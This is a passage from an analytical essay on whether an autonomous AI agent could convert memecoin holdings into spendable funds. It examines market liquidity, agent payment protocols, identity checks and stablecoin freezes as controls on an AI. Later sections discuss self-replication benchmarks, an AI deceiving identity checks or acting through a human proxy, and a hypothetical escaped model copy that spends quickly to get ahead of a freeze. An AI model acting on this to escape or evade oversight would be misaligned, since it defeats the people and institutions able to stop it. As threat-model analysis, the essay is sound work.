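An AI could carry out several of these methods better than most people. It could sell tokens for months without getting bored or panicking, and watch dozens of markets at all hours. It could add collateral before a loan reached its threshold, or withdraw its money from a pool as soon as the price peaked. These advantages would be greatest over an amateur such as the LOBSTAR recipient.

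An AI's advantage over professionals is probably small, because they already use software to split orders. Hyperliquid's tool, for example, executes a piece of the order every 30 seconds for up to a day. In *RL-Exec*, Duflot and Robineau (2025) trained an AI agent to time bitcoin sales and tested it on market records from February 2020, with simulated price impact. It beat a schedule of equal pieces by about 0.02% of the amount sold over half an hour and 0.23% over two hours, or $2,300 on a $1 million sale. Newer AI systems might do better, but this agent was compared only with simple schedules, so its advantage over professionals' software could be smaller.

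In Almgren and Chriss's model, skill at predicting prices adds little to the proceeds of a large sale. A trader who spots a pattern in price movements can profit by shifting some sales from one moment to another. This profit depends on the pattern and the market's liquidity, not on the size of the holding, whereas the cost of selling grows with the holding. In their worked example, the profit ranges from $19 to $257 a day, depending on how strong the pattern is, while the expected cost of selling a million shares is at least $660,000.

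Selling in many markets at once raises the proceeds only if the markets have separate buyers. Li's simulated sales used the best routes the program could find, and the tokens priced through ether still lost most of their marked value. A better search might recover some of that loss, but it couldn't extract more than the pools contained.

### Selling in public

An AI also couldn't stop others from watching its wallet. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) notes that traders can use public transaction records to find the most profitable wallets and copy their trades. People also watch large holders. The day before the forced sales, Arkham warned that Egorov's loans were close to the threshold. After Ayrey announced that his project would buy more GOAT, CoinGape (2025) reported that Lookonchain had spotted a large holder exchanging $1.2 million of FARTCOIN for GOAT. Vasileva writes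 that many people attributed the trade to Truth Terminal's team.

Sellers can sometimes get a better price by announcing their orders in advance. Barone and Lillo found that announced orders on Hyperliquid moved the price by about 0.1 percentage points less than similar unannounced ones. Other traders responded by offering to take the other side, and there was little sign of anyone trading ahead of the announced orders. A likely reason is that a trader with secret news would lose by announcing a slow sale, so buyers can take an announcement as a sign that the seller has no such news.

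This finding may not apply to a famous AI selling a memecoin. The traders on Hyperliquid chose whether to announce their orders, most of which were small, and they traded contracts whose value didn't depend on who held them. People bought GOAT partly because of its connection to Truth Terminal, so if the bot's wallet had started selling, even slowly and openly, the sale itself would have hurt the price.

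## Does thin trading matter to an agent that spends slowly or pays in tokens?

An agent may never need to convert all its tokens to dollars at once. If it spends a few thousand dollars a day on computing and data, it can sell that much in tokens each day and barely move the price. If its suppliers accept the token itself, it doesn't have to sell at all. On this view, a thin market limits only how fast an agent can spend, and a patient agent could eventually spend most of its marked value.

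Selling tokens in small daily amounts brings in close to their marked value, but only while other people keep buying. Paying suppliers in tokens works if the suppliers want to keep them. Otherwise the suppliers have to sell them in the same thin market.

### A year of small sales

Suppose an agent's token trades in a constant-product pool with $250,000 on its dollar side. Every day the agent sells a fixed number of tokens, worth $2,500 at the starting price. Over a year it sells tokens worth $912,500 at that price.

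If other buyers bring the price back to its starting level before each sale, the agent loses only 1% to slippage. It collects $2,475 a day, or about $903,000 over the year. Selling the same tokens all at once would bring in about $196,000.

If nobody else trades, selling slowly also brings in about $196,000, because a constant-product pool without fees pays the same total for the same number of tokens, however quickly they are sold. The agent gets $2,475 on the first day, $628 on the hundredth and $116 on the last, when the price has fallen by 95%. An agent that needs $2,475 every day would have to sell more tokens each day and would use up its year's supply in 79 days.

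The difference comes entirely from other people's money. To restore the price each day, buyers must put back the $2,475 that the agent took out, which adds up to $903,000 over the year. The pool still holds $250,000 at the end of the year, so those buyers have paid for everything the agent spent.

The new buyers also have to buy what other holders sell. Xiang, Rish and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Memecoin Fragility* that the 100 largest addresses typically held more than 70% of a large memecoin's supply, and sometimes more than 90%. Some of these addresses may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for many customers. But if ten large holders each followed the agent's schedule, buyers would have to bring in more than $20,000 a day to keep the price steady.

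An agent that sells slowly also risks other holders selling first. If they sold tokens marked at $250,000 before the agent had sold any, its year's supply would fetch about $81,000 instead of $196,000. An agent that doubts that demand will last should therefore sell early and spend the dollars slowly. It would then hold stablecoins, which their issuer may be able to freeze.

### How long buyers keep coming

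The most favorable evidence comes from Mongardini and Mei, who tracked memecoins for three months from October 2024. Of these coins, 34% rose in price, 34% fell and the rest did not trade, so about half of those that traded ended higher. But those were good months for memecoins. Xiang and colleagues report that Dogecoin's daily trading volume reached a record that November. The percentages also leave out 361 coins with no recent price, many of which had probably lost all their value. And a few small purchases can raise the price of a coin whose market could not absorb $2,500 of sales a day.

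Over longer periods, many tokens stop trading altogether. Of the 31,797 memecoins that *MemeChain* (2026) collected up to mid-October 2024, nearly half had no transactions after December 15, and 5.7% had stopped trading within 24 hours of launch. Lee's *Dead Coins* counts 53.2% of the tokens once listed on the tracking site GeckoTerminal as no longer actively traded by the end of 2025. The count includes tokens from pump.fun, a site for launching memecoins, only if they had "graduated" to open trading. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* found 4,338 graduated tokens in September 2025, and notes that only the most popular ones, such as GOAT, reach centralized exchanges.

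Sometimes the pool's money disappears before a slow seller can reach it. In a rug pull, a token's creators suddenly take the money out, for example by withdrawing their deposits. *Early Rug Pull Detection on Solana* (2026) studied 1,961 tokens that had survived their first 12.5 minutes and found that 39% later ended in a rug pull. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who measured 76,469 rug-pulled tokens from early 2025 and found that half lasted less than 36 minutes, too short for an agent selling once a day to make more than one sale.

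Most of these tokens never had much of a following, but a token that makes an agent rich on paper has usually attracted some attention. The length of rallies is therefore a better guide to how long such an agent could keep finding buyers. Wintermute, the market maker that sold Crypto Relief's SHIB, reports that the average rally in altcoins (tokens other than bitcoin) lasted about 19 days in 2025, down from around 60 in 2024. The Block's *Wintermute OTC data shows crypto liquidity clustered in BTC and ETH* gives these figures as medians, puts the 2024 figure at 61 days, and quotes the firm as saying that the memecoin cycle "collapsed" early in 2025.

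The table applies those lengths to the example above. Buyers restore the price every day until the rally ends, after which nobody else trades.

| Days on which buyers restore the price | Agent's proceeds over the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $196,000 |
| 19 | $241,000 |
| 61 | $339,000 |
| 365 | $903,000 |

With a 19-day rally, selling slowly brings in only 23% more than selling everything on the first day. This estimate is rough because it assumes a steady price, while a real rally raises the price and interest may fade gradually. An agent that expected a short rally could sell faster while it lasted, but larger daily sales would increase the price impact it was trying to avoid.

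A few memecoins, including Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, have kept attracting buyers for years. The first half of the objection would largely be right for an agent that held one of those. But Truth Terminal's GOAT had lost 99% of its peak market cap by June 2026.

### Who bears the discount when an agent pays in tokens?

Consider a supplier who has to pay rent and electricity in dollars, and so plans to sell any tokens it receives. To end up with P dollars from a pool with y dollars in it, the supplier needs tokens with a marked value of

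M = P / (1 − P/y)

For the pool with $250,000, this gives the following prices.

| The agent's bill | Marked value of the tokens the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,004 |
| $25,000 | $27,800 |
| $125,000 | $250,000 |
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $250,000 | No amount is enough |

A careful supplier paid in tokens would charge extra in case their price fell before it sold them. In Xiang and colleagues' data, the gap between a day's highest and lowest price averaged 15% of the previous day's closing price for the Trump token and 4% for ether.

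Small bills cost the agent almost nothing extra, but splitting a large budget among many suppliers doesn't avoid the limits in the table, because the suppliers sell their tokens in the same market the agent would have used. If a hundred suppliers each sell, the last one gets the price left after the other 99 sales. Together they can't get more than the pool's $250,000 unless new buyers arrive. If the token gets its dollar price through a hub token, the suppliers also share the hub's market with everyone else who is selling, as Li describes.

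A supplier who overlooks this might accept tokens at their marked value and take the loss. The agent would gain once, but the supplier would probably charge more next time or ask for dollars.

A supplier who wants to keep the tokens has no reason to charge extra to cover the cost of selling them. In effect, the supplier is a new buyer who provides work instead of dollars. Early employees of startups accept shares in place of some of their salary for a similar reason. The objection is most convincing here, because an agent with devoted fans might get software, artwork and publicity this way even if its token had hardly any liquidity. But the agent could get only what its supporters were able to provide. Few fans have data centers, and an ordinary cloud company has to pay its bills in dollars. Supporters who have received tokens many times may also decide that they own enough and start to sell.

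There is little evidence that agents pay for much in their own tokens. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was a gift, and the recipient quickly sold the tokens. Truth Terminal's team sold its FARTCOIN before talking about hiring people and buying equipment.

Sellers who can name the token they want for automated payments almost always choose a stablecoin. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain data firm TRM Labs, examined $52.68 million of payments through x402, the most widely used system for payments by software. The stablecoin USDC made up 99.6% of that, leaving about $210,000 for all other tokens combined. Nearly every merchant in the catalog asked for USDC. This preference is partly technical, because x402 relies on a signing feature built into USDC. The data also exclude informal deals between an agent and its fans.

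### What agents can buy with stablecoins

x402 takes its name from a status code, "402 Payment Required", that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for a future payment system. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, launched the protocol in May 2025. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something, such as a web search.
2. The server replies with a price, an address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
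3. The agent signs an authorization for that amount with its private key.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the result.

The buyer needs no account with the seller, and nobody has to approve the payment. The sums are usually tiny. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites the data firm Chainalysis, which found that more than 87% of x402 payments on the Base blockchain were for less than 10 cents. As Visa itself points out, a fixed card fee would be far larger than such a payment.

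Three other protocols compete with or complement x402. Google's AP2 verifies that a user has authorized an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a person buy from a merchant inside a chat. Both assume a human customer, so they offer less to an agent acting alone. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, is for transactions between machines. According to Dune, a blockchain data service, an agent using MPP can approve a spending limit once and then make many small payments without recording each one on a blockchain. More than 100 services supported MPP at launch, including Dune, which sells data queries at $0.05 a credit to agents without a Dune account.

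Agents usually get money from their developers, who put USDC in a wallet as an allowance. Large companies now sell ready-made tools for this, including Amazon's AgentCore Payments and Base MCP, which links agents to accounts on Base, according to Particle News. Grigera Naón reports that in late 2025 the median wallet waited 73 days after receiving money before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. That suggests regular use, but it also means that most of these agents depend on a person who can stop funding them.

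The largest category of purchases is answers from other AI models, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which draws on the same Chainalysis study. A typical answer might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents. Data and search services come next. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* names three sellers. Firecrawl collects the contents of web pages for a cent per query, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images. All three also take cards, but with x402 an agent can try them once without a subscription.

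An agent that buys a model's answer pays for computing time but doesn't control the computer. This is enough to get help with a task, but to run a copy of itself, the agent would need a server where it could install its own software. Grigera Naón mentions purchases of computing power only in general terms. Many ordinary shops also refuse agents that have money. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block AI agents that can already pay.

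### Genuine purchases and manufactured traffic

By the third quarter of 2026, Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. FintecDaily puts the total across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. These totals are a poor measure of how much agents buy. Anyone can create x402 payments almost for free because facilitators pay the network fees, and services have a reason to inflate their counts because those with more transactions place higher in public rankings.

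Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tried to separate real purchases on Base from the rest by following the money. They traced where each payer's funds came from and where the recipient sent them, and grouped wallets that shared a funder into clusters. Of 136.7 million payments over 280 days, they sorted

- 21% as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed cluster,
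- 64% as internal, because payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster,
- 15% as payments to someone outside any cluster they could identify.

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal cluster, a funder's wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. This cost the cluster about $6,900 in total. Internal payments may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for many customers could leave similar records.

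The dollar value of real demand is very uncertain. Of the $44.1 million in payments studied, Ling and colleagues could show only $187,861 going from unconnected payers to services in the main x402 catalog. The true total could be as high as $20.3 million, because some recipients outside the catalog may be private businesses and some internal payments may reflect real demand. The catalog also looks much larger than the actual market. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

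Payments also fell sharply on January 1, 2026, the day the largest facilitator began charging a fee. The fee would cause such a drop if much of the traffic existed only because it was free, but some of the biggest clusters were winding down at about the same time.

Hodge used a different filter, which removed payments from wallets to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left about half of the money. Hodge then used a loose test and a strict test to look for payers that behaved like agents, which is harder because a simple script leaves the same record. The loose test accepted any payer making small payments of varying amounts. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining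 money, depending on the test. The strict test may miss real agents that pay one service repeatedly.

A third count, Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), covers every payment in August 2026 that used x402's signing method, including those that didn't go through x402. A single program for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Two loops of repeated payments made up 83% of the payments that looked like agents' purchases. In one, a wallet on Base had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. Bitquery estimates that agents spent about $57,000 on Base and Polygon that month, but the other loop, on Polygon, moved that much by itself. The Base wallet spent a similar amount, so the total was probably closer to $110,000.

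| Estimate | Total value | Value left after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $188,000 to $20.3 million between independent parties |
| Hodge, three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely commerce, including $154,000 to $1.9 million by agents |
| Bitquery, five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | About $110,000 by agents, mostly in two loops |

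All three agree that agents spend far less than the totals suggest. There are also few payers. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a small tracking site, shows that 446 addresses make 87% of the agent payments it records, and that about half of all paying addresses have paid only once.

A small group of sellers does seem to be established. On Base, about 1,300 sellers received ten or more payments in July 2026, and Bitquery found that roughly three quarters of them were still being paid in August. Among the 95 busiest, 97% were. Fewer than 5% of the sellers with under ten payments in July received any in August.

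Hodge estimates that agents together spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. At $2,475 a day, the agent in the example would spend seven to fifteen times that. The payment method could handle this amount, since Bitquery found a single $10 million transfer that used the same kind of signature. The agent might have more trouble finding enough sellers of what it wanted. Because nearly all of those sellers ask for USDC, an agent with a fortune in memecoins would still have to sell its coins first.

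## When do identity checks and freezes stop the money?

Suppose an agent has sold its memecoins and now holds $200,000 in USDC. It can make small purchases through x402 without identifying itself. To hire staff, rent an office or buy a rack of GPUs, it will usually need money in a bank account, or a supplier willing to take a large payment in USDC. An AI has no legal identity to present, so identity checks can block it even if it has done nothing wrong. A freeze can also prevent the agent from spending its USDC, even though it holds the private key, but freezes nearly always follow a report or a legal order.

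### Who can stop a payment

| Party | What it can do | What usually prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Block an address so that its tokens cannot move | A police request, a court order or a sanctions listing |
| Operators of a blockchain | Override the holder's key, on some networks | A very large theft |
| Exchange or other off-ramp | Refuse to open an account, or hold a deposit | A failed identity check, or funds from a suspicious source |
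| Bank | Reject a transfer or close an account | The same |
| Supplier | Refuse the order | Its own policy, or sanctions law |
| Court | Order any of the others to hold assets or hand them over | A lawsuit or a prosecutor's request |

The program that runs a stablecoin checks transfers against a list of blocked addresses. The issuer can freeze a wallet in one transaction by adding its address to the list, and the program then rejects any attempt to send the tokens. The holder still has the private key, and the wallet may still display $200,000, but the spendable value is zero. Asking the issuer for dollars doesn't help either, because the issuer controls the reserves as well as the program. A forfeiture complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Approximately 868,247 USDT* (2025), describes Tether, the company behind the stablecoin USDT, as managing both.

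An issuer can also replace frozen tokens with new ones. After thieves took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, Circle agreed to create replacement tokens if US prosecutors win the case, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). The government would not need the thieves' keys.

On some networks, a small group can override the private key for any token. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council for emergencies, while Bitcoin and Ethereum have no such council. After the Binance theft, Arbitrum's council moved stolen assets without the attackers' key, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

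A centralized exchange can stop money most easily, because it usually holds its customers' keys and can decline to make a transfer. This only works for transfers that go through the exchange's own systems. Binance could suspend ordinary withdrawals during the theft, but the attackers had already set up permissions on the blockchain that let them move tokens without using the withdrawal system. Those permissions kept working until Binance revoked them.

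### What the law requires

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks and exchanges to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. They must also pass on the sender's and recipient's details for transfers of $3,000 or more. The GENIUS Act, signed on July 18, 2025, applies similar duties to stablecoin issuers. It also requires US issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, as AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* explains. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

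In the EU, exchanges and stablecoin issuers need a license under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) and must by law freeze the funds of anyone on the EU's sanctions lists. Since December 30, 2024, exchanges there have had to collect the names of both sender and recipient for every crypto transfer, however small. If a customer moves more than €1,000 between the exchange and a private wallet, it must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet.

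These rules cover companies and their direct customers. Someone who gets USDC from a liquidity pool has no account with Circle and doesn't have to prove their identity to it. The agent with $200,000 may therefore not face an identity check until it tries to convert the USDC into money in a bank.

An agent can skip the exchange and the bank by paying a supplier that accepts USDC directly. Ordinary sellers have no general duty to identify their customers, although they must not deal with people under sanctions. Many still ask for something an AI lacks, such as a payment card or a phone. Registering a website for Truth Terminal required a security code that only Ayrey could receive.

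### Can an AI pass an identity check?

An exchange typically asks a new customer for a government document and a live picture of their face. A company has to show its registration papers and name the people who own or control it. An AI cannot honestly meet either requirement in its own name, so it must have a person or company open the account, or deceive the exchange.

Passing an identity check honestly is often easy. A foundation like Truth Terminal's can open a bank account as any other nonprofit can, provided that real people run it. The money can then enter the banking system, but the check gives the authorities a named person to question.

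Deception also works sometimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint* describes North Korean IT workers who allegedly got past security and due diligence checks to find jobs, including at blockchain companies. The case is evidence that a determined group can defeat such checks, but weak evidence about what an AI could do alone, because the workers were people with government support and the checks were run by employers rather than a bank.

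*RepliBench*, a 2025 UK AI Security Institute study by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested AI models more directly. It split the task of spreading copies of a model across the internet into 20 kinds of smaller task, such as getting money, renting computers and keeping a copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. The models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks.

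The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives success rates on its self-replication tests of 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for models from 2025. These are averages over many tasks, so a model could score 60% and still fail every identity check. But the models that failed identity checks were released by early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so it would be unwise to assume that the newer models still fail.

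*RepliBench* also tested models working without human help. An agent with one cooperative adult, or enough money to pay one, doesn't need the skill the tests measured.

### How often issuers freeze tokens

In April 2026, Tether reported that it had frozen a total of more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion in connection with US authorities. It also reported helping in more than 2,300 cases and working with over 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT after the Binance theft. Adding that to the April total gives about $5.9 billion, excluding any other freezes since April.

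Circle had frozen far less before that theft. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counted blocked addresses on the blockchains themselves.

| Issuer, 2023–2025 | Addresses blocked | Amount frozen | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether (USDT) | 7,268 | $3.29 billion | about $453,000 |
| Circle (USDC) | 372 | $109 million | about $293,000 |

Part of the difference comes from how people use the tokens. More USDT is in circulation, and AMLBot found that it had a larger share of illicit transactions. But the two companies also follow different policies.

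Tether freezes funds in more situations. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, reports that Tether often freezes addresses at the request of police before any formal legal proceedings. Tether also freezes wallets on the US sanctions list, and sometimes freezes wallets based on its own analysis of the blockchain, without any request.

Circle's terms of use would let it do the same. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page on a Florida defense lawyer's website, quotes them as letting Circle block addresses that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be linked to illegal activity. However, Circle's chief executive said in April 2026 that the company freezes USDC only when a court or law enforcement directs it to, according to *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism* (Miller, 2026).

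The chief executive was responding to criticism that Circle had been slow to act after a theft from Drift, a crypto trading platform. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes a letter to Congress in which New York prosecutors made a more serious complaint, that Circle had failed to honor court orders to return stolen funds to victims. They suggested Circle had a motive, since it keeps the reserves behind the tokens and collects the interest for as long as the tokens stay frozen. Circle said it could not comply with the orders.

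This dispute matters a great deal to victims but has much less bearing on what a holder can spend. A thief whose USDC is frozen can't use it, whether or not the victim ever gets it back. The share frozen is therefore a better measure of how well these controls would restrain an AI than the share recovered, which better measures how well they serve victims.

Circle has reason to be cautious, because freezes can hit the wrong people. In 2026 it froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One belonged to a blockchain bridge that many unrelated people use. AMLBot writes that a manual check would have caught the mistake, but that apparently neither the forensics firm, Circle, nor the court did one.

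### Two thefts from exchanges

Large thefts are the best available test of these controls because the thieves are skilled and want to cash out, and everyone in the industry is looking for the money. The two largest on record involved tokens that are easy to sell, so the main obstacle was not a lack of buyers, which had stopped the Poly Network attacker from cashing out. US authorities blame both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

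| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | about $1.5 billion | about $6.36 billion |
| Frozen | $30.5 million (2%) as of August 2026 | about $2.7 billion (42%) |
| Recovered | $48.4 million (3%) as of August 2026 | $28 million (0.4%) as of December 2, 2026 |
| Untraced | about 28% after two months | No clear figure; at most about 20% soon after the theft |
| Speed | Over $1 billion laundered within six months | 28% frozen within 40 minutes |

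The Bybit thieves took ether and a token that represents staked ether. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so Bybit had to rely on exchanges to stop the money when it passed through them. Five days after the theft, the FBI, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), asked private companies to help. By then the thieves had converted some of the ether to bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses.

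The exchange eXch kept handling the stolen funds after Bybit asked it to block them (Devitt, 2025, *Elliptic Says Lazarus Group Using eXch To Launder Stolen Funds*). German authorities later shut it down. The analysis firm Elliptic found that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion in the first six months, mainly through suspected Chinese over-the-counter traders (Crowdfund Insider, *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*). That is over two thirds of the stolen funds, or more than $5 million a day. Private buyers of stolen tokens probably demand a discount, so the thieves may have received considerably less.

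Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, reported in April 2025 that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and 4% was frozen. Tracing did not lead to much recovery. In August 2026, nearly 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians were holding another $30.5 million, which left about 95% of the stolen money beyond its reach.

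The Binance theft went differently because much of the money was in stablecoins. The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites the analysis firm TRM Labs. Circle's freeze was about seven times as much USDC as it had frozen before. Within roughly an hour, the two companies had blocked about $2.4 billion, or 38% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

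Circle acted quickly even though its policy is to wait for the authorities. Official direction can evidently arrive very quickly for the largest theft in the industry's history. A Secret Service official, quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), said that the agency's investigators helped identify and freeze funds within minutes. Victims of smaller crimes cannot expect such a fast response.

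TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) puts the frozen total at about $2.7 billion and estimates that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. The remaining $1.3 billion, about 20% of the stolen total, is harder to account for. It may include money that the attackers had already moved on, and perhaps the paper value of smaller tokens that fell in price when the attackers sold them.

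Other estimates of the frozen share are close to TRM's 42%. Elliptic estimated 44%, and Binance said just under half on the morning after the theft, as Martin (2026) reported in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*. On November 23, the Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion, but that figure combines assets that were frozen, seized or returned. Bureaucracy Times warns against adding the announcements together, because the same tokens can appear in several of them. For example, an issuer might freeze a wallet, a court might then restrain it, and prosecutors might later ask to take ownership.

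*DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are seeking more than $1.1 billion in USDC. Since their request covers tokens already under restriction, Circle must have frozen at least $277 million more after the first night. Returning the money takes longer than freezing it. On December 2, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called a $28 million recovery the first major one.

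When a network freezes tokens, a long fight over ownership can follow. In spring 2026, Arbitrum seized about $71 million in tokens after a theft from KelpDAO, another crypto project. People with court judgments against North Korea then asked a New York court to keep the tokens frozen so that they could collect their damages (Law360 docket, *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea*). Aave, a lending project whose users had lost money in the theft, countered that a thief never becomes the lawful owner of stolen property, so a thief's creditors have no claim on it (Inabinet, *Arbitrum faces restraining order as North Korea victims target seized KelpDAO funds*).

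These cases suggest that a capable group can keep most of what it steals if it steals ether, and a little over half if it steals a mixture. An AI would have some of the same advantages, such as working quickly across many networks. But the Bybit thieves also needed exchanges and traders willing to handle money that the FBI was looking for. An AI would have to find willing exchanges and traders too, which North Korea's hackers have had years to do.

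### A holder nobody has reported

Both exchanges noticed the thefts immediately and could tell the issuers which addresses to block. An agent that was given its tokens, as Truth Terminal was, or earned its money by selling a service has no victim to report it. Circle would normally have no reason to act against that agent's wallet, and Tether would have one only if its own monitoring flagged something.

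Any given wallet is fairly unlikely to be frozen. By AMLBot's count, Tether blocked between six and seven addresses a day in 2023–2025. But an agent's balance could still be large enough to matter. The average blocked USDT address held about $453,000, more than the marked value of Truth Terminal's wallet when it first became famous, though a few very large freezes may have raised the average.

Issuers can freeze an innocent user's wallet because of the other wallets it has transacted with. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets issuers froze after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers. Issuers block the whole address, not just the suspicious tokens, so a famous agent that receives gifts from strangers runs a higher risk than a little-known one.

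Holders can also lose access for purely technical reasons. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses, notes that Circle froze USDC on the Flow blockchain when it stopped supporting the token there. A person or company can ask the issuer to lift a freeze, or go to court. An AI with no human representative can't sue, and would have trouble proving to the issuer that it was the rightful owner of the funds.

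An AI's lack of a legal identity would not protect its wallet from a freeze, because a court needs to know which address holds the assets but not who controls it. Bybit's court order covers unidentified holders, whom the lawsuit names as "John Doe" defendants. In US forfeiture cases the tokens are the defendant, as in *United States of America v. Approximately 868,247 USDT*.

Finding a legal reason to freeze the money would be harder. Suppose a developer discovers that a copy of its model has escaped and is paying for servers with donated USDC. The developer could argue that the copy is stolen property, or that whoever runs it is committing a crime, but no court has settled such a case. Under Circle's stated policy, the developer would have to persuade the police or a court before Circle froze the USDC. If the donations were in Tether's USDT instead, Tether might freeze them at the request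 of the police while the legal question was still open.

Any delay benefits the agent, because a freeze does not reverse purchases it has already made. If the agent with $200,000 spends $2,475 a day and nobody reports it for a month, it will have spent about $74,000 on goods and services by the time the issuer blocks its address. The freeze will stop it from spending the remaining $126,000. If it had spent the whole $200,000 on the first day, perhaps on servers paid for a year in advance, the issuer would have nothing left to freeze, and only the server company could still cut off the agent's access to the servers.

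## Can an asset be both easy to sell and hard to seize?

An agent that fears a freeze can swap its USDC for an asset that no company controls, but that asset may have fewer buyers. CoinDesk's *How $330M BTC Hacker May Have Doubled Down on Monero Derivatives* (2025) described this choice after a suspected thief converted bitcoin into Monero, a token designed to hide who pays whom. Tether's USDT would have been easier to trade in large amounts but easier to freeze. The general claim is that the assets with the most buyers tend to have an issuer or bank that can block them, while assets that nobody can block are harder to spend or to sell in quantity.

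Regulation contributes to this trade-off. Monero conceals the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, so exchanges struggle to carry out the checks the law requires. More than 73 exchanges dropped it in 2025, according to the crypto news site HODL FM. DL News' *Why did Monero just hit an all-time high?* reports that a ban on privacy tokens by Dubai's financial regulator took effect on January 12, 2026, and that an EU ban on listing them starts in 2027. Each exchange that drops Monero leaves it with fewer buyers, so the privacy that makes it hard to seize also makes it hard to sell. Bitcoin has no issuer either, but anyone can trace its payments on a public ledger, and the large exchanges have kept it.

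### Six kinds of asset compared

On April 28, 2025, the 24-hour trading volume was $26.54 billion for bitcoin and $306.84 million for Monero, according to Coinspeaker, a ratio of 86 to 1 even though the suspected thief's purchases had probably raised Monero's total. The gap in order-book depth was even larger. CoinDesk put Monero's depth at the time at about $1 million for each 2% of price, while Basis Desk's *Talos* (2026) reports that bitcoin had $72 million of orders within 1% of the market price in November 2026, after a fall of as much as 33%.

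Monero's daily trading volume in June 2026 was still around $300 million. CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT* gives $319 million, and Le (2026), in *Monero Surges as Suspected $120M Laundering Trail Unfolds*, gives $303 million. Trading volume doesn't matter for bank deposits and stablecoins when a supplier accepts them directly, because the holder doesn't need to sell them first.

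| Asset | Size of the market | Who can freeze it | How traceable it is | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | No sale needed | The bank, or a court | The bank knows the customer's name | Nearly every supplier |
| USDT and USDC | Worth about $1 each; one address received $120.2 million of USDT in a single transfer (June 2026) | The issuer | Public ledger | Exchanges, and nearly all x402 sellers (USDC) |
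| Bitcoin | $72 million of orders within 1% of the price (November 2026) | No issuer; exchanges can hold deposits | Public ledger, though mixing services obscure it | Exchanges and some merchants |
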